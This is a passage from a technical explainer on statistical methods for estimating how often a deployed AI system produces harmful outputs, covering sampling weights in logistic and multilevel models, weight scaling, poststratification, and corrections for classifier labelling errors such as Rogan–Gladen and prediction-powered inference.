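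Unweighted logistic regression also works in one extreme case of informative sampling. In a *case-control* design, researchers include every case and a small fraction of the non-cases. An AI company could use this design if an automatic grader had already labelled the whole log and the company wanted people to code the topics of a sample. If the logistic model is correct, the unweighted regression gives the right coefficients for topics, and only the intercept is wrong. If the sample contains all the harmful turns and 1 in 1,000 harmless ones, the intercept is too high by ln(1,000), or 6.9. In a French study of oesophageal cancer that Lumley and Scott reanalysed, weighting raised the variance of the alcohol and tobacco coefficients by 50% when these were continuous variables, but made little difference when they were grouped. If the logistic model is wrong, the unweighted coefficients do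 not estimate the census parameter.

### Testing whether the weights matter

A simple correlation can miss a relationship between weights and outcomes. In a study of childcare providers, *A Bayesian Hierarchical Hurdle Beta-Binomial Model for Survey-Weighted Bounded Counts* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.04 between the weights and whether a provider served infants, but a relationship became detectable once the regression included other variables.

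DuMouchel and Duncan proposed a test of whether the weighted and unweighted coefficients in a linear regression differ by more than chance. The analyst can do this by multiplying each variable by the weight, adding these products to the unweighted regression, and testing whether their coefficients are all zero. Their version doesn't cover cluster samples or selection based on the outcome.

Kott describes a version that works for logistic regression and for samples of users:

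1. Duplicate every labelled turn, and keep both copies under the same user.
2. Give the first copy its sampling weight and the second copy a weight of 1.
3. Replace the variables x with (x, x) in the first copy and (x, 0) in the second.
4. Fit one regression to all the copies and calculate the sandwich variance by user.

The first half of the coefficients are the unweighted estimates, and the second half are the differences between the weighted and unweighted ones. The analyst tests whether these differences are zero.

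A non-significant test result does not show that the weights are unnecessary. Suppose dropping them adds as much error through bias as it removes through greater precision. Lumley and Scott's result implies that, for a single coefficient, a test at the 5% level then has at most a 17% chance of detecting the bias. Using such a test to choose between the weighted and unweighted regressions can also distort later tests on the same data. Lumley and Scott recommend fitting both and examining where they differ. Researchers rarely run such a test and sometimes just follow the custom in their field, according to *Are Survey Weights Needed?* (Bollen, Biemer and colleagues, 2016).

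When a sample is aimed at risky conversations, the company already knows that selection is related to harm, so it should keep the weights unless the score belongs in the regression. If the weights also differ between products, the company can remove this variation by using *stabilised weights*, which are the original weights divided by a function of the regression's variables. For example, it can divide each weight by the average weight in its product, which preserves the correction for risk within products. If the regression includes product and is correct, the comparison between versions still estimates the same quantity. In Lumley and Scott's blood pressure example, stabilising the weights recovered part of the precision lost by using the original weights.

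## How do sampling weights enter a multilevel model?

A multilevel model gives each user a separate level of risk. It can therefore show whether a low rate of harm comes from a few users who break the rules constantly or from many users who each get a rare bad reply, which the regressions in the previous section can't do. It is harder to weight than those regressions, because the analyst needs one weight for each user and another for each of that user's turns. The weights can also distort the results when users supply only a few turns each.

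### A logistic model with user effects

The model adds one term to the earlier logistic regression:

ln(pᵢⱼ/(1 − pᵢⱼ)) = β₀ + β₁ × (coding tool) + β₂ × (API) + uⱼ.

pᵢⱼ is the probability that turn i of user j is harmful. The chat app is the baseline, so β₁ and β₂ compare the other two products with it. The *random effect* uⱼ raises or lowers the log-odds of harm in all of user j's turns. The model assumes the users' random effects are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ.

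Suppose σ is 2, and a chat-app user with u = 0 gets harmful outputs in 0.01% of turns. The middle 95% of users then have odds of harm between 1/50 and 50 times that user's odds. If all users are equally active, the riskiest 2.5% account for about half of all harmful turns.

The model can also make predictions for users outside the sample by treating them as further draws from the same distribution. With these values, about 1 new user in 100 would have harmful outputs in more than 1% of turns. The model can also estimate the share of users with at least one harmful turn, which weights alone can't do when only a few turns per user are sampled. If every user has 100 turns, that share is 4.9%. It would be 6.9% if all users had the same risk and the total number of harmful turns stayed the same.

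Software often reports an intraclass correlation on the log-odds scale, σ²/(σ² + π²/3), which is 0.55 here. The design effect formula uses the correlation between two labels from the same user, which is only about 0.02.

### Small groups and few products

The analyst can add a second random effect for each combination of product and language. The estimate for a small group then also uses data from the other groups, which survey statisticians call borrowing strength. Parker and colleagues note that this reduces the variance of estimates for groups with few sampled units and gives an estimate even for groups with none.

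The table shows the effect when the typical group has a rate of 0.1% and the groups' log-odds have a standard deviation of 0.7. For simplicity, it leaves out the user effects.

| Labelled turns in the group | Harmful turns | Direct rate | Rate from the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 0% | 0.09% |
| 200 | 2 | 1% | 0.22% |
| 20,000 | 200 | 1% | 0.98% |

The model pulls the small groups strongly towards the typical rate and barely changes the large one. This makes the estimates steadier but can hide a real problem. If the true rate of harmful replies in some rare language is 1% of turns, the second row understates it by more than a factor of four. The company should label more turns from such a group.

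Three or four products are too few for a random effect, so the model above gives each product its own coefficient, known as a *fixed effect*. Asparouhov and Muthen note in *Multilevel Modeling of Complex Survey Data* that modelling effects at the cluster level takes a relatively large number of clusters. With four products, even if their effects followed a normal distribution, the 95% interval for the standard deviation of those effects would run from about 0.6 to 3.7 times the estimate. A random effect would also add little, because each product usually has enough data for its own estimate and the company wants to know about these products rather than products in general. There are enough API customers to give them random effects.

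### When one turn leads to another

The model assumes that a user's turns are independent once uⱼ is fixed, so it treats turns ten seconds apart the same way as turns three weeks apart. But a user whose request fails may repeat it in slightly different words, and one who gets part of a harmful answer may press for the rest.

Suppose all users are alike, but only one session in 1,000 contains any harmful turns, and half of the turns in that session are harmful. The prevalence is 0.05%. If the company labels several turns from a single session per user, the data look as if 0.1% of users had harmful outputs in half of all their turns. The model would then predict a high rate next month for any user whose labeled session included harmful turns, although the correct prediction is 0.05% for every user.

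A separate random effect for each session can distinguish a bad session from a risky user, but only if the sample includes, for many users, several sessions with several turns each. To account for escalation, the analyst can add a variable for whether the previous turn was harmful, which requires labelling that turn too. The sandwich variance clustered by user still gives valid standard errors for the coefficients as the model defines them, but it doesn't correct σ or the predictions.

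### One weight for the user and another for the turn

If the company draws user j with probability πⱼ, the user weight is wⱼ = 1/πⱼ. If it then draws turn i with probability πᵢ|ⱼ, given that the user is in the sample, the conditional turn weight is wᵢ|ⱼ = 1/πᵢ|ⱼ. The two-level log pseudo-likelihood is

ℓ = Σⱼ wⱼ ln ∫ exp[Σᵢ wᵢ|ⱼ ln f(yᵢⱼ | u)] φ(u) du.

Here f(yᵢⱼ | u) is pᵢⱼ for a harmful turn and 1 − pᵢⱼ for a harmless one, both calculated for a user with random effect u. The normal density φ(u) describes how common each value of u is. The calculation has three steps:

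1. For a given u, add up the log-probabilities of the user's labels, each multiplied by its turn weight.
2. Convert the sum back to a probability and average it over all possible values of u.
3. Take the logarithm, multiply it by the user weight and add the results for all sampled users.

The overall weight, wⱼ × wᵢ|ⱼ, is enough for an ordinary regression but not for this multilevel model. *Weighting for Unequal Selection Probabilities in Multilevel Models* (Pfeffermann, Skinner and colleagues, 1998) explains that the log-likelihood for the whole log isn't a simple sum over turns, so weighting each sampled turn can't estimate it.

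For example, a company could sample 1 user in 1,000 and label all of that user's turns, or sample 1 turn in 1,000 from every user. The overall weight is 1,000 in both designs. In the first design, the user weight is 1,000 and the turn weight is 1. An analyst who used 1,000 as the turn weight would treat a user with one harmful turn in ten as if they had 1,000 in 10,000. The calculation would put that user's risk at almost exactly 10%, although ten turns are compatible with a wide range of risks. Chance differences would count as real differences between users, and the estimate of σ would be much too large.

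Pfeffermann and colleagues point out that bias can arise even in a self-weighting sample, where every unit has the same overall chance of selection. In the earlier population, 90 users have 3 turns each and 10 heavy users have 300 turns each. If the company draws users in proportion to their turn counts and labels one turn per draw, the unweighted rate per turn is correct. But 92% of the draws select heavy users, who make up only 10% of the population. Without user weights, the model would mainly describe the spread of risk among heavy users.

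### User weights when the company drew turns directly

Many samples have no user stage, so the analyst has to work out the user weights afterwards. If the company selects each turn independently with probability π, a user with T turns enters the sample with probability

πⱼ = 1 − (1 − π)^T.

If each turn is sampled with probability π = 1/1,000, a user with 3 turns has a 0.3% chance of entering the sample and a weight of 334, while a user with 300 turns has a 26% chance and a weight of 3.9. The conditional turn weight is πⱼ/π, where πⱼ is user j's chance of entering the sample. To calculate πⱼ, the analyst needs T, the number of turns in the log, for every sampled user.

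Savitsky and Williams (2019), in *Pseudo Bayesian Mixed Models under Informative Sampling*, propose another weight, which also works when turns have unequal probabilities. They add up the overall weights of a group's sampled units and divide by the group's size in the population. A user with 300 turns, two of them sampled with a weight of 1,000 each, gets a weight of 2,000/300 = 6.7. With only one sampled, the weight would be 3.3. If the weight counts as zero whenever the sample misses the user, it averages exactly 1 over repeated samples, so the weights add up to the right number of users on average. They tested this on samples of 500 units drawn directly from a population of 5,000. For every number of groups they tried, estimates of the variance between groups were better with the weights than without them.

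Correct weights can't make up for a lack of repeated observations of the same users. If users have 30 turns each and the company samples 1 turn in 1,000, only about 1 sampled user in 70 contributes more than one turn. With a single yes-or-no label per user, the data contain practically no information about σ, because a population of identical users with a rate of 0.072% would produce the same kind of sample as the population with σ = 2. Sampling turns uniformly is normally best for estimating an overall rate, but the company has to label several turns from the same users to learn how risk varies between them.

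### Scaling the turn weights

In an ordinary weighted regression, multiplying every weight by the same number leaves the coefficients unchanged. In the two-level model, this holds for the user weights but not the turn weights. The sum of a user's turn weights acts as the number of turns observed from that user, so large turn weights overstate how much information the sample contains about each user.

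The error can be large even when every turn has an equal chance of selection. Asparouhov (2006), in *General Multilevel Modeling with Sampling Weights*, calculates it for a linear model with a variance of 0.5 between clusters and 2 within them. With five sampled units per cluster and unscaled weights, the estimated variance between clusters is too large by about 2/5 = 0.4. Pfeffermann and colleagues found a similar effect in a survey of psychiatric symptoms among 9,608 British adults in 200 postal areas, where the estimated variance between areas was 0.117 with unscaled weights and 0.070 with scaled ones.

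There are two common ways to scale the weights. *Actual-size scaling* makes each user's turn weights add up to the number of turns sampled from that user. *Effective-size scaling* makes them add up to Kish's effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw². For a user with four sampled turns, the calculation could look like this:

| | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unscaled | 10 | 10 | 10 | 70 | 100 |
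| Actual size | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2.8 | 4 |
| Effective size | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.35 | 1.92 |

Scaling can badly bias the estimated rate when the company oversamples risky turns but labels only one turn per user. Suppose every user has 100 turns, one of which a classifier has flagged. As in the earlier example, flagged turns are harmful 5% of the time and others 0.01% of the time. The company draws users at random and picks one turn from each, with the flagged turn 99 times as likely to be chosen as any other. Half of the labelled turns are therefore flagged. Before scaling, a flagged turn has a weight of 2 and an unflagged one a weight of 198. Both kinds of scaling change every weight to 1, because they make each user's weights sum to 1 when only one turn is labelled. The estimated rate is therefore 2.5%, the raw share of harmful turns in the sample, instead of 0.06%.

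Asparouhov describes a variant that also divides the user weight by the scaling factor, which leaves the product of the two weights unchanged and would restore the 0.06% in the example. He recommends it only if the turn weights are unrelated to the users' random effects after accounting for the model's variables. Risk-targeted sampling usually violates this condition, because risky users tend to have more flagged turns. He simulated a similar violation with a true mean of 0.5. As the sample per cluster grew from 5 to 100 units, the error in the estimated mean stayed at about 0.16 with the variant but fell from 0.23 to 0.02 with plain actual-size scaling.

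Automatic scaling also causes a problem when an analyst studies one product by setting the weights of all other turns to zero. Asparouhov and Muthen warn that some software counts the zero-weight observations when it rescales. For a user with eight chat turns and two coding turns, each coding turn could get a weight of 5 instead of 1. Deleting the chat turns before fitting the model avoids this.

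### Bias when users supply few turns

Scaling reduces the small-sample bias but can't remove it, because the turn weights are inside the integral over u. Suppose a user has one harmful and one harmless turn, and the company samples one of the two at random with a weight of 2. At a value of u where the chance of harm is 10%, the probability of both labels is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The weighted sample gives either 0.1² = 0.01 or 0.9² = 0.81, which average 0.41. The logarithms average to the correct value, but the model must average the probabilities over u before taking the logarithm. The error shrinks only as the number of turns from each user grows, so adding more users doesn't help.

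Pfeffermann and colleagues measured this bias in a linear model. In each of 1,000 simulations, they generated a population of 300 clusters and sampled 35, with selection related to the outcome at both stages. The true variance between clusters was 0.2.

| Units sampled per cluster | No weights | Unscaled weights | Effective-size scaling | Actual-size scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 0.191 | 0.197 | 0.188 | 0.191 |
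| 9 | 0.158 | 0.220 | 0.137 | 0.169 |

With nine units per cluster, every method was off by at least 10%. The overall mean was much easier to estimate. Its true value was 1, and the weighted estimates for the samples in the table averaged 1.00, compared with 1.41 and 1.48 without weights. The paper tentatively recommends actual-size scaling.

Asparouhov tested a logistic model with actual-size scaling. Both the intercept and the effect of one variable varied between clusters, each with a true variance of 0.5. His design sampled negative outcomes two or three times as often as positive ones.

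| Oversampling of negative outcomes | Units per cluster | Average estimated variance of the intercept | Average estimated variance of the variable's effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 1 | 5 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| 3 to 1 | 20 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| 2 to 1 | 5 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| 2 to 1 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

With 3-to-1 oversampling and five units per cluster, the model overestimated the variance of the intercept by almost 80%. Increasing the cluster size to 20 removed most of this bias, but the 95% interval for the average intercept then contained the true value in only 78% of samples, down from 89%. The remaining bias in the average was small, but the standard error was also small, so the interval missed the true value more often.

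Harmful outputs are probably a harder case than Asparouhov's simulation. About 60% of the outcomes in the simulated population were positive, so even five units from a cluster usually included both positive and negative outcomes. When the harm rate is below 0.1%, nearly all users have only harmless turns in the sample. The even split between flagged and unflagged conversations also used an oversampling ratio of 99 to 1, compared with 3 to 1 in the simulation.

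Unequal turn weights can inflate the estimated variance between clusters even when the weights are unrelated to the outcome. In another of Asparouhov's simulations, with five units per cluster and an intraclass correlation of 0.05, weights that cut the effective sample size by 22% doubled the estimate, and weights that cut it by 36% more than tripled it. He also found that the bias grows as the intraclass correlation falls, so it is likely to be larger for properties that are only weakly concentrated within users.

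He suggests trusting the two-level estimates if clusters have more than ten sampled units on average, or if the weighted and unweighted means differ by less than 0.3 standard deviations of the outcome. The second condition is unsafe for rare harms. In the even split, the unweighted rate of 2.5% is 42 times the true rate of 0.06%, but the two differ by only 0.16 standard deviations because the outcome varies so much. If neither condition holds, he recommends an ordinary weighted regression with standard errors that account for clustering.

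A better sampling design can avoid most of the problem. Asparouhov shows that user weights alone cause no small-cluster bias, because each user's whole set of labels then acts as a single observation in an ordinary pseudo-likelihood. The company could therefore sample users by risk score, then label a simple random sample of each user's turns. In this design, actual-size scaling correctly sets every turn weight to 1. But random turns from a risky user include fewer harmful ones than turns picked by their own risk scores.

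### Pairwise likelihood

Yi, Rao and Li proposed another solution in 2016, which moves the turn weights outside the integral. Their *pairwise composite likelihood*, as Savitsky and Williams describe it, uses pairs of units from the same cluster:

ℓ = Σⱼ wⱼ Σᵢ<ₖ wᵢₖ|ⱼ ln ∫ f(yᵢⱼ | u) f(yₖⱼ | u) φ(u) du.

The weight wᵢₖ|ⱼ is one divided by the probability that turns i and k are both sampled, given that user j is sampled. Because each weight multiplies a logarithm, the weighted sum is an unbiased estimate of the same sum over all pairs in the deployment log, no matter how few turns each user supplies. Savitsky and Williams report that Yi, Rao and Li's method removed more bias in small clusters than Rabe-Hesketh and Skrondal's 2006 estimator, which uses the two-level formula above.

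Weighting pairs of turns requires their joint selection probabilities, which outside analysts rarely have, although a company can calculate them for its own design. The number of pairs grows quickly, from 1 for a user with two labelled turns to 190 for a user with 20, so heavy users can dominate the estimate. Users with a single labelled turn contribute nothing because they form no pairs.

### Bayesian models with two sets of weights

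Savitsky and Williams instead use a *Bayesian* model, which starts from a prior distribution for the unknown quantities and updates it with the data. Their *pseudo-posterior* also applies weights to the distribution of the random effects:

∏ⱼ [∏ᵢ f(yᵢⱼ | uⱼ)^(wᵢⱼ)] × φ(uⱼ)^(wⱼ) × prior for the coefficients and σ.

Here wᵢⱼ is the overall turn weight, and both products cover only sampled users and turns. Software draws values of every uⱼ together with the coefficients and σ, so it doesn't have to integrate over u first. Given the random effects, the log of the weighted part is a weighted sum, as in an ordinary pseudo-likelihood. The second weight matters because a sample that over-represents risky users has a different distribution of uⱼ from the population.

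They compared this method with the pairwise one on simulated counts, with an average of two or five sampled units per group. The Bayesian estimates were about as accurate on average as those from simple random samples, but the pairwise estimates of the variance between groups were biased and erratic.

Williams, Savitsky and Srivastava (2020), in *Pseudo-Bayesian Estimation of One-way ANOVA Model in Complex Surveys*, tested a continuous outcome in 100 populations, each with 2,000 clusters of 40 units, and drew 200 clusters from each population. Their estimator had little bias with ten units per cluster, except when selection within clusters was extremely skewed towards high outcomes. When selection within clusters was random, five units were enough. The pairwise method consistently underestimated the variance between clusters. However, the Bayesian estimates stayed biased in a test where some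 clusters had almost no chance of selection, much like users whose turns all have very low risk scores.

Both comparisons come from the Bayesian method's developers, and neither includes yes-or-no outcomes, let alone rare ones. The proof that the estimates approach the true values assumes that the number of units per cluster grows, so it gives no guarantee for users with two or three turns. Savitsky and Williams add that the method's intervals are often too narrow without a further correction for the sampling design.

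### From the model to a rate for the log

A common mistake is to report the rate for an average user, meaning one with u = 0. In the first example this is 0.01%, but the average rate over all users is

∫ p(u) φ(u) du = 0.072%,

which is seven times as high. The log-odds of harm are symmetric around the average user, but the probabilities are not. A user two standard deviations below the average has a rate close to zero, while one two standard deviations above has a rate of 0.54%. For rare harms, the ratio between the two figures is roughly e^(σ²/2), or 7.4 when σ is 2.

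The analyst then combines the groups in proportion to their known traffic, which is called *poststratification*. If group c has N_c turns in the log and an average rate of p_c, the overall rate is

P = Σ N_c p_c / Σ N_c.

Suppose the log has 8 million chat turns and 2 million coding turns, and σ is 2 in both products.

| | Turns in the log | Rate for a user with u = 0 | Rate averaged over users |
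|---|---|---|---|
| Chat app | 8 million | 0.010% | 0.072% |
| Coding tool | 2 million | 0.040% | 0.273% |
| Both, weighted by traffic | 10 million | 0.016% | 0.112% |

The correct figure is 0.112%. If the company labelled equal numbers of turns from each product and didn't poststratify, it would get 0.17%.

This average over u counts every user equally, so it is below the rate per turn if heavy users are riskier than light ones. The analyst can correct this by adding activity level to the model and to the groups used for poststratification, since the company knows how many turns each user had.

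Poststratifying to the known numbers of flagged and unflagged turns can also replace the turn weights, if the model includes the flag and only the flag affected which of a user's turns were sampled. This avoids the scaling problem, but the flag may be less reliable in some languages than in others, and the model has to allow for that. As Parker and colleagues explain, poststratification assumes that units within a group are interchangeable. It therefore can't correct for selection on variables that weren't used to define the groups.

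The model's estimate of the overall rate also depends heavily on the assumed normal distribution. In the first example, half of the harmful turns come from the riskiest 2.5% of users, and a sample of a few thousand people includes few of them. If 0.1% of users break the rules in half their turns and nobody else does, no normal distribution of log-odds fits well. The company should therefore rely on the ordinary weighted estimate for the overall rate and compare the model's estimate with it. If the two differ by more than sampling error can explain, the model's rates for small groups and predictions for new users are also suspect.

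## What if an imperfect classifier supplies the labels?

Every estimate so far has treated the labels as correct. An AI model usually labels large samples, as in the OpenAI and Pinterest measurements, and sampling weights can't correct its mistakes. When harm is rare, the most damaging mistakes are *false positives*, harmless turns labelled harmful.

Suppose 0.05% of turns are harmful. The labeller flags 90% of the harmful turns (its *sensitivity*) and 0.1% of the harmless ones (its *false-positive rate*). In a random sample of a million turns, the result is on average:

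| | Turns | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 500 | 450 |
| Harmless | 999,500 | 1,000 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 1,450 |

The measured rate is 0.145%, almost three times the true rate, and only 31% of the flags are correct. The usual 95% margin of error would be 0.007 percentage points, so the interval would lie far above the true rate. Labelling more turns would narrow the interval but would not correct this bias.

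Dobi and colleagues approximate the relative error for rare harms as f/P − (1 − r + f), where P is the true rate, r the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate. In the example, this is 2 − 0.1 = 1.9, so the estimate is 190% too high. Catching every harmful turn would raise the reported rate to 0.15%, while halving the false-positive rate instead would lower it to 0.095%.

A validation set can hide the problem. If half of its examples are harmful, this labeller flags 45% of the set, which is slightly too few, and 99.9% of its flags are correct. That second percentage, called *precision*, depends on how common harm is, so precision in a balanced set is a poor guide to precision in the log. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a model that checked whether recommended items were in a catalogue made 8 false positives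 and 16 false negatives, but its overall rate was off by only 4 percentage points. The same error rates would not cancel to the same degree in a set with a different prevalence.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If the company knows the labeller's error rates, it can work backwards from the measured rate. Rogan and Gladen published the method in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to AI labellers. The flagged share Q consists of the harmful turns that the labeller catches and the harmless ones that it flags by mistake:

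Q = rP + f(1 − P) = f + (r − f)P.

Solving for P gives

P = (Q − f)/(r − f).

In the example, (0.145% − 0.1%)/(0.9 − 0.001) returns the true rate of 0.05%.

The result depends heavily on f. If the false-positive rate is 0.1% but the company believes it is 0.05%, the formula gives 0.106%, more than twice the true rate of harmful outputs. A validation set with 1,000 harmless examples is too small to distinguish these false-positive rates reliably. It would contain an average of 1 false positive at the higher rate and 0.5 at the lower rate, and the chance of seeing none would be 37% at the higher rate and 61% at the lower. Even with 20,000 examples, where the expected counts are 20 and 10, choosing between the rates with the best cut-off on the false-positive count would be wrong about one time in ten.

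The margin of error has to include this uncertainty. With v₀ harmless and v₁ harmful validation examples, all independent,

Var(P̂) ≈ [Var(Q̂) + (1 − P)²f(1 − f)/v₀ + P²r(1 − r)/v₁] / (r − f)².

With 1,000 harmless examples, uncertainty about f alone gives a standard error of 0.11 percentage points, twice the rate being estimated. Uncertainty about r barely matters, because the formula multiplies it by P². *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes choosing the mix of validation examples that makes the interval shortest. Here the best mix has about 210 harmless examples for every harmful one, so a balanced validation set wastes almost half its labels for this purpose.

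Correcting for the classifier's errors can take more labelling than it saves. To estimate the true rate to within 0.01 percentage points with 95% confidence, the company would need about 475,000 harmless validation examples. Experts labelling random turns without a model would reach the same precision after about 190,000. A separate validation set is worthwhile only if the false-positive rate is well below the prevalence or the company can reuse the estimated error rates many times. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing them across AI systems assumes the labeller has the same error rates on each, and that the correction becomes unstable when r − f is small because the formula divides by it.

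If the measured rate is below the estimated false-positive rate, the corrected rate is negative. In the catalogue study, one set had only three validation examples of items outside the catalogue, and three of its four corrected rates fell below zero. The correction is also useless when the labeller flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes this problem for AI agents that handle transactions, where the labeller found only about a fifth of the known defects and reported none in one dataset. The paper adds that this fifth is a share of defect types, whereas correcting a rate per turn requires the sensitivity per turn.

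### Experts check a random part of the sample

A company can avoid estimating r and f separately by having a model label a large random sample and experts label a random subset of it. This is *two-phase sampling*, in which the first phase collects cheap information about many units and the second collects expensive information about a few. The experts should not see the model's labels. The catalogue study's labelling form displayed them, which the paper acknowledges pulls people towards agreeing.

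Suppose the model has flagged 1,450 of a million turns and experts label 10,000 of the million. They find five harmful turns, four of which the model had flagged. The model had also flagged ten harmless turns in this part, for a total of 14 flags. The *difference estimator* starts with the model's rate for the whole sample and adds the average difference between the expert's label y and the model's label ŷ:

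P̂ = 0.145% + (5 − 14)/10,000 = 0.055%.

This is right on average however bad the model is, because a mistake that raises its rate in the whole sample lowers the correction by the same amount on average. If n₁ is the number of turns the model labels and n₂ the number the experts label, the variance is approximately

P(1 − P)/n₁ + (1 − n₂/n₁) × S²/n₂,

where S² is the variance of the differences y − ŷ. The term P(1 − P)/n₁ is what would remain if experts labelled the whole million.

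In the example, the difference estimator has a standard error of 0.033 percentage points. The experts' labels alone give a rate of 0.050% with a standard error of 0.022 percentage points, so using the model has made the estimate less precise. This happens because the experts' labels are now used to estimate how often the experts and the model disagree, and they disagree on 11 turns, while only five are harmful. For rare harms, the difference estimator is more precise than the experts' labels alone only if more than half of the model's flags are correct.

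The *regression estimator* fixes this by giving the model's labels less influence:

P̂ = (experts' rate) + λ × (model's rate in the whole sample − model's rate in the experts' part).

The best λ is the covariance of y and ŷ divided by the variance of ŷ. For rare harms, this ratio is close to the share of flags that are correct, here 4/14 or 0.29. The estimate becomes 0.050% + 0.29 × (0.145% − 0.140%) = 0.051%, with a standard error of 0.020 percentage points.

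The company would gain far more by choosing which turns the experts check. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) recommends Neyman allocation, which assigns more labels to groups where the model's errors vary most. If experts check all 1,450 flagged turns and 8,550 of the others, and the results are weighted to match, the standard error falls to about 0.008 points. This is risk-targeted sampling with the model's verdict as the risk score, and it has the same weakness. About 65% of such samples include none of the 50 harmful turns that the model missed, and the estimate is then 0.045%, with a margin of error that is much too small.

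### Prediction-powered inference

Machine-learning researchers call the same idea *prediction-powered inference* (PPI), after a 2023 paper of that name, which describes its results as generalising tools from survey sampling. Mozer shows that for an average, such as a rate, the original PPI estimator is identical to the difference estimator that Cassel, Särndal and Wretman published in 1976. A later version, PPI++, has the same formula as the regression estimator. PPI differs from the survey methods mainly in that it usually targets the rate of the underlying process, not the rate in the log.

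The gain depends on R², the squared correlation between the model's labels and the experts'. With a well-chosen λ and a very large first phase, n expert labels give about the same precision as n/(1 − R²) expert labels used alone. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, tested this approach on 83 questions from two US surveys, using census data to predict people's answers. For averages, the best conventional prediction models raised the effective sample size by about 7% to 12%, and language models raised it by less than 3%. A model that reads the conversation it labels should do better than one that predicts answers from data such as age and income. In the running example, R² is 0.28, which raises the effective sample size by 39%. If the false-positive rate fell from 0.1% to 0.01%, R² would be 0.74 and the effective sample size would be almost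 four times the number of expert labels.

The basic formulas assume equal weights. Wei and Zhu use a weighted version:

P̂ = Σaᵢŷᵢ/Σaᵢ + Σwᵢ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)/Σwᵢ.

The sums with weights aᵢ cover the turns the model labelled, and those with weights wᵢ cover the turns experts labelled. Both sets of weights must represent the same population. The same correction works for the weighted score equation of a regression, so a company can use it to compare versions or products. But a labeller that improves the estimate of an overall rate may improve a comparison only slightly. In tests of this correction, the gains were usually smaller for regression coefficients than for averages.

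*Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling* (Kluger, Lu and colleagues, 2025) provides bootstrap intervals for weighted, stratified and clustered expert samples. The intervals are valid for large samples, regardless of the model's quality. Five harmful turns and ten false positives are too few to count as a large sample here, and Wei and Zhu warn that the correction can be unstable when there are very few expert labels or independent sampling units.

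### Errors that repeat within users, languages and products

A classifier's errors can be clustered even when the harm is not. One that flags a novelist's murder scene as a threat will probably flag the novelist's next chapter too. It may also mislabel text written in a particular dialect, or label ordinary security work in a coding tool as an attack.

If experts label a uniform random part of a uniform random sample of turns, repeated errors on the same user's turns need no special treatment when estimating the rate in that log, for the same reason that repeated harm doesn't. They matter if the company sampled users first or wants to apply the error rates to later traffic. Suppose a validation sample has 20,000 harmless turns, ten from each of 2,000 users, and the labeller flags 20 of them. If the false positives come from 20 different users, the estimated false-positive rate of 0.1% has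 a standard error of 0.02 percentage points. If they all come from two novelists, the standard error is 0.07 points, and the company can no longer rule out a rate near zero or as high as 0.2%.

Hong, Lim and Bae (2026), in *Beyond Point Estimates*, simulated this problem for sensitivity and *specificity* (one minus the false-positive rate). When all the units in a cluster were strongly and equally correlated, 95% intervals that ignored the clusters contained the true value about 18% to 33% of the time. Intervals based on differences between clusters contained it 92% to 95% of the time. The calculation for the false-positive rate is the same as the earlier one for sampled users, but restricted to harmless turns.

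Published corrections don't always account for clustering in the classifier's errors. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a model to judge whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made similar points, and corrected the results with error rates from 164 validation pairs. Its bootstrap resampled whole papers to allow for clustering in the measured rate, but drew the validation errors as if they were independent. If the model's errors cluster within papers, the intervals are too narrow.

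In *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference*, Broska and Howes (2026) studied a face recognition system whose errors were clustered within Japanese television news broadcasts. The system had labelled 67,062 frames from 2,266 broadcasts. People had checked every frame, so they knew the true share showing the prime minister was 10.9%. The system's errors had an intraclass correlation of 0.50 within broadcasts. Ordinary PPI++ intervals contained the true share in only 25% to 54% of simulations. Intervals that treated each broadcast as a cluster contained it in 93% to 95% of simulations, except when only 5% of the broadcasts had human labels, where the figure was 88%.

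In the simulations with 5% of frames labelled by people, concentrating the labels in whole broadcasts instead of spreading them widely nearly doubled the typical error. Their method allows people to label only some of a cluster's units, which Kluger and colleagues' cluster bootstrap doesn't. However, the choice of units can't depend on the model's predictions, so their method doesn't cover a design that sends flagged turns to experts.

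For a sample of m users, with expert turns drawn separately within each user, the analyst can calculate the standard error directly. Each user's contribution is

dⱼ = Σaᵢ(ŷᵢ − Q̂)/Σaᵢ + Σwᵢ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ − D̂)/Σwᵢ,

where the sums in the numerators cover only user j's turns, Q̂ is the model's weighted rate and D̂ is the weighted average difference between expert and model. The standard error is √(m/(m − 1) × Σdⱼ²). Adding the two parts before squaring matters because they come from the same users. Wei and Zhu point out that separate variances can simply be added only if the two samples are independent.

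Validation samples need weights as well. Suppose a company validates its labeller on equal numbers of conversations with high and low risk scores, although high-scoring conversations make up only 1% of the log. The labeller flags 2% of harmless conversations with high scores and 0.08% of those with low scores. Its false-positive rate for the whole log is about 0.1%, but the unweighted validation sample gives about 1%. Using the 1% figure to correct a measured rate of 0.145% would produce a negative prevalence.

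A labeller's error rates measured on one product may also be wrong for another. Suppose the true rate of harmful turns is 0.05% in both a chat app and a coding tool, and the labeller catches 90% of them in both. Its false-positive rate is 0.05% in the chat app and 0.3% in the coding tool. The measured rate for the coding tool is 0.345%. Correcting it with the chat app's error rates gives 0.33%, more than six times the true rate.

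A single correction for all products can still give the right overall rate if the experts' sample covers them in the right proportions, but comparisons between products would be wrong, and more labels would not help. Mozer shows this for experiments, where a pooled correction cancels out of the difference between two groups, so the estimate still includes the full difference in their labelling errors. The same problem affects comparisons between two versions of an AI system if, for instance, the newer one writes longer replies that the labeller misclassifies more often. Experts can fix this by labelling a random sample from each group, so that each group can be corrected separately.

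### What OpenAI and Pinterest do

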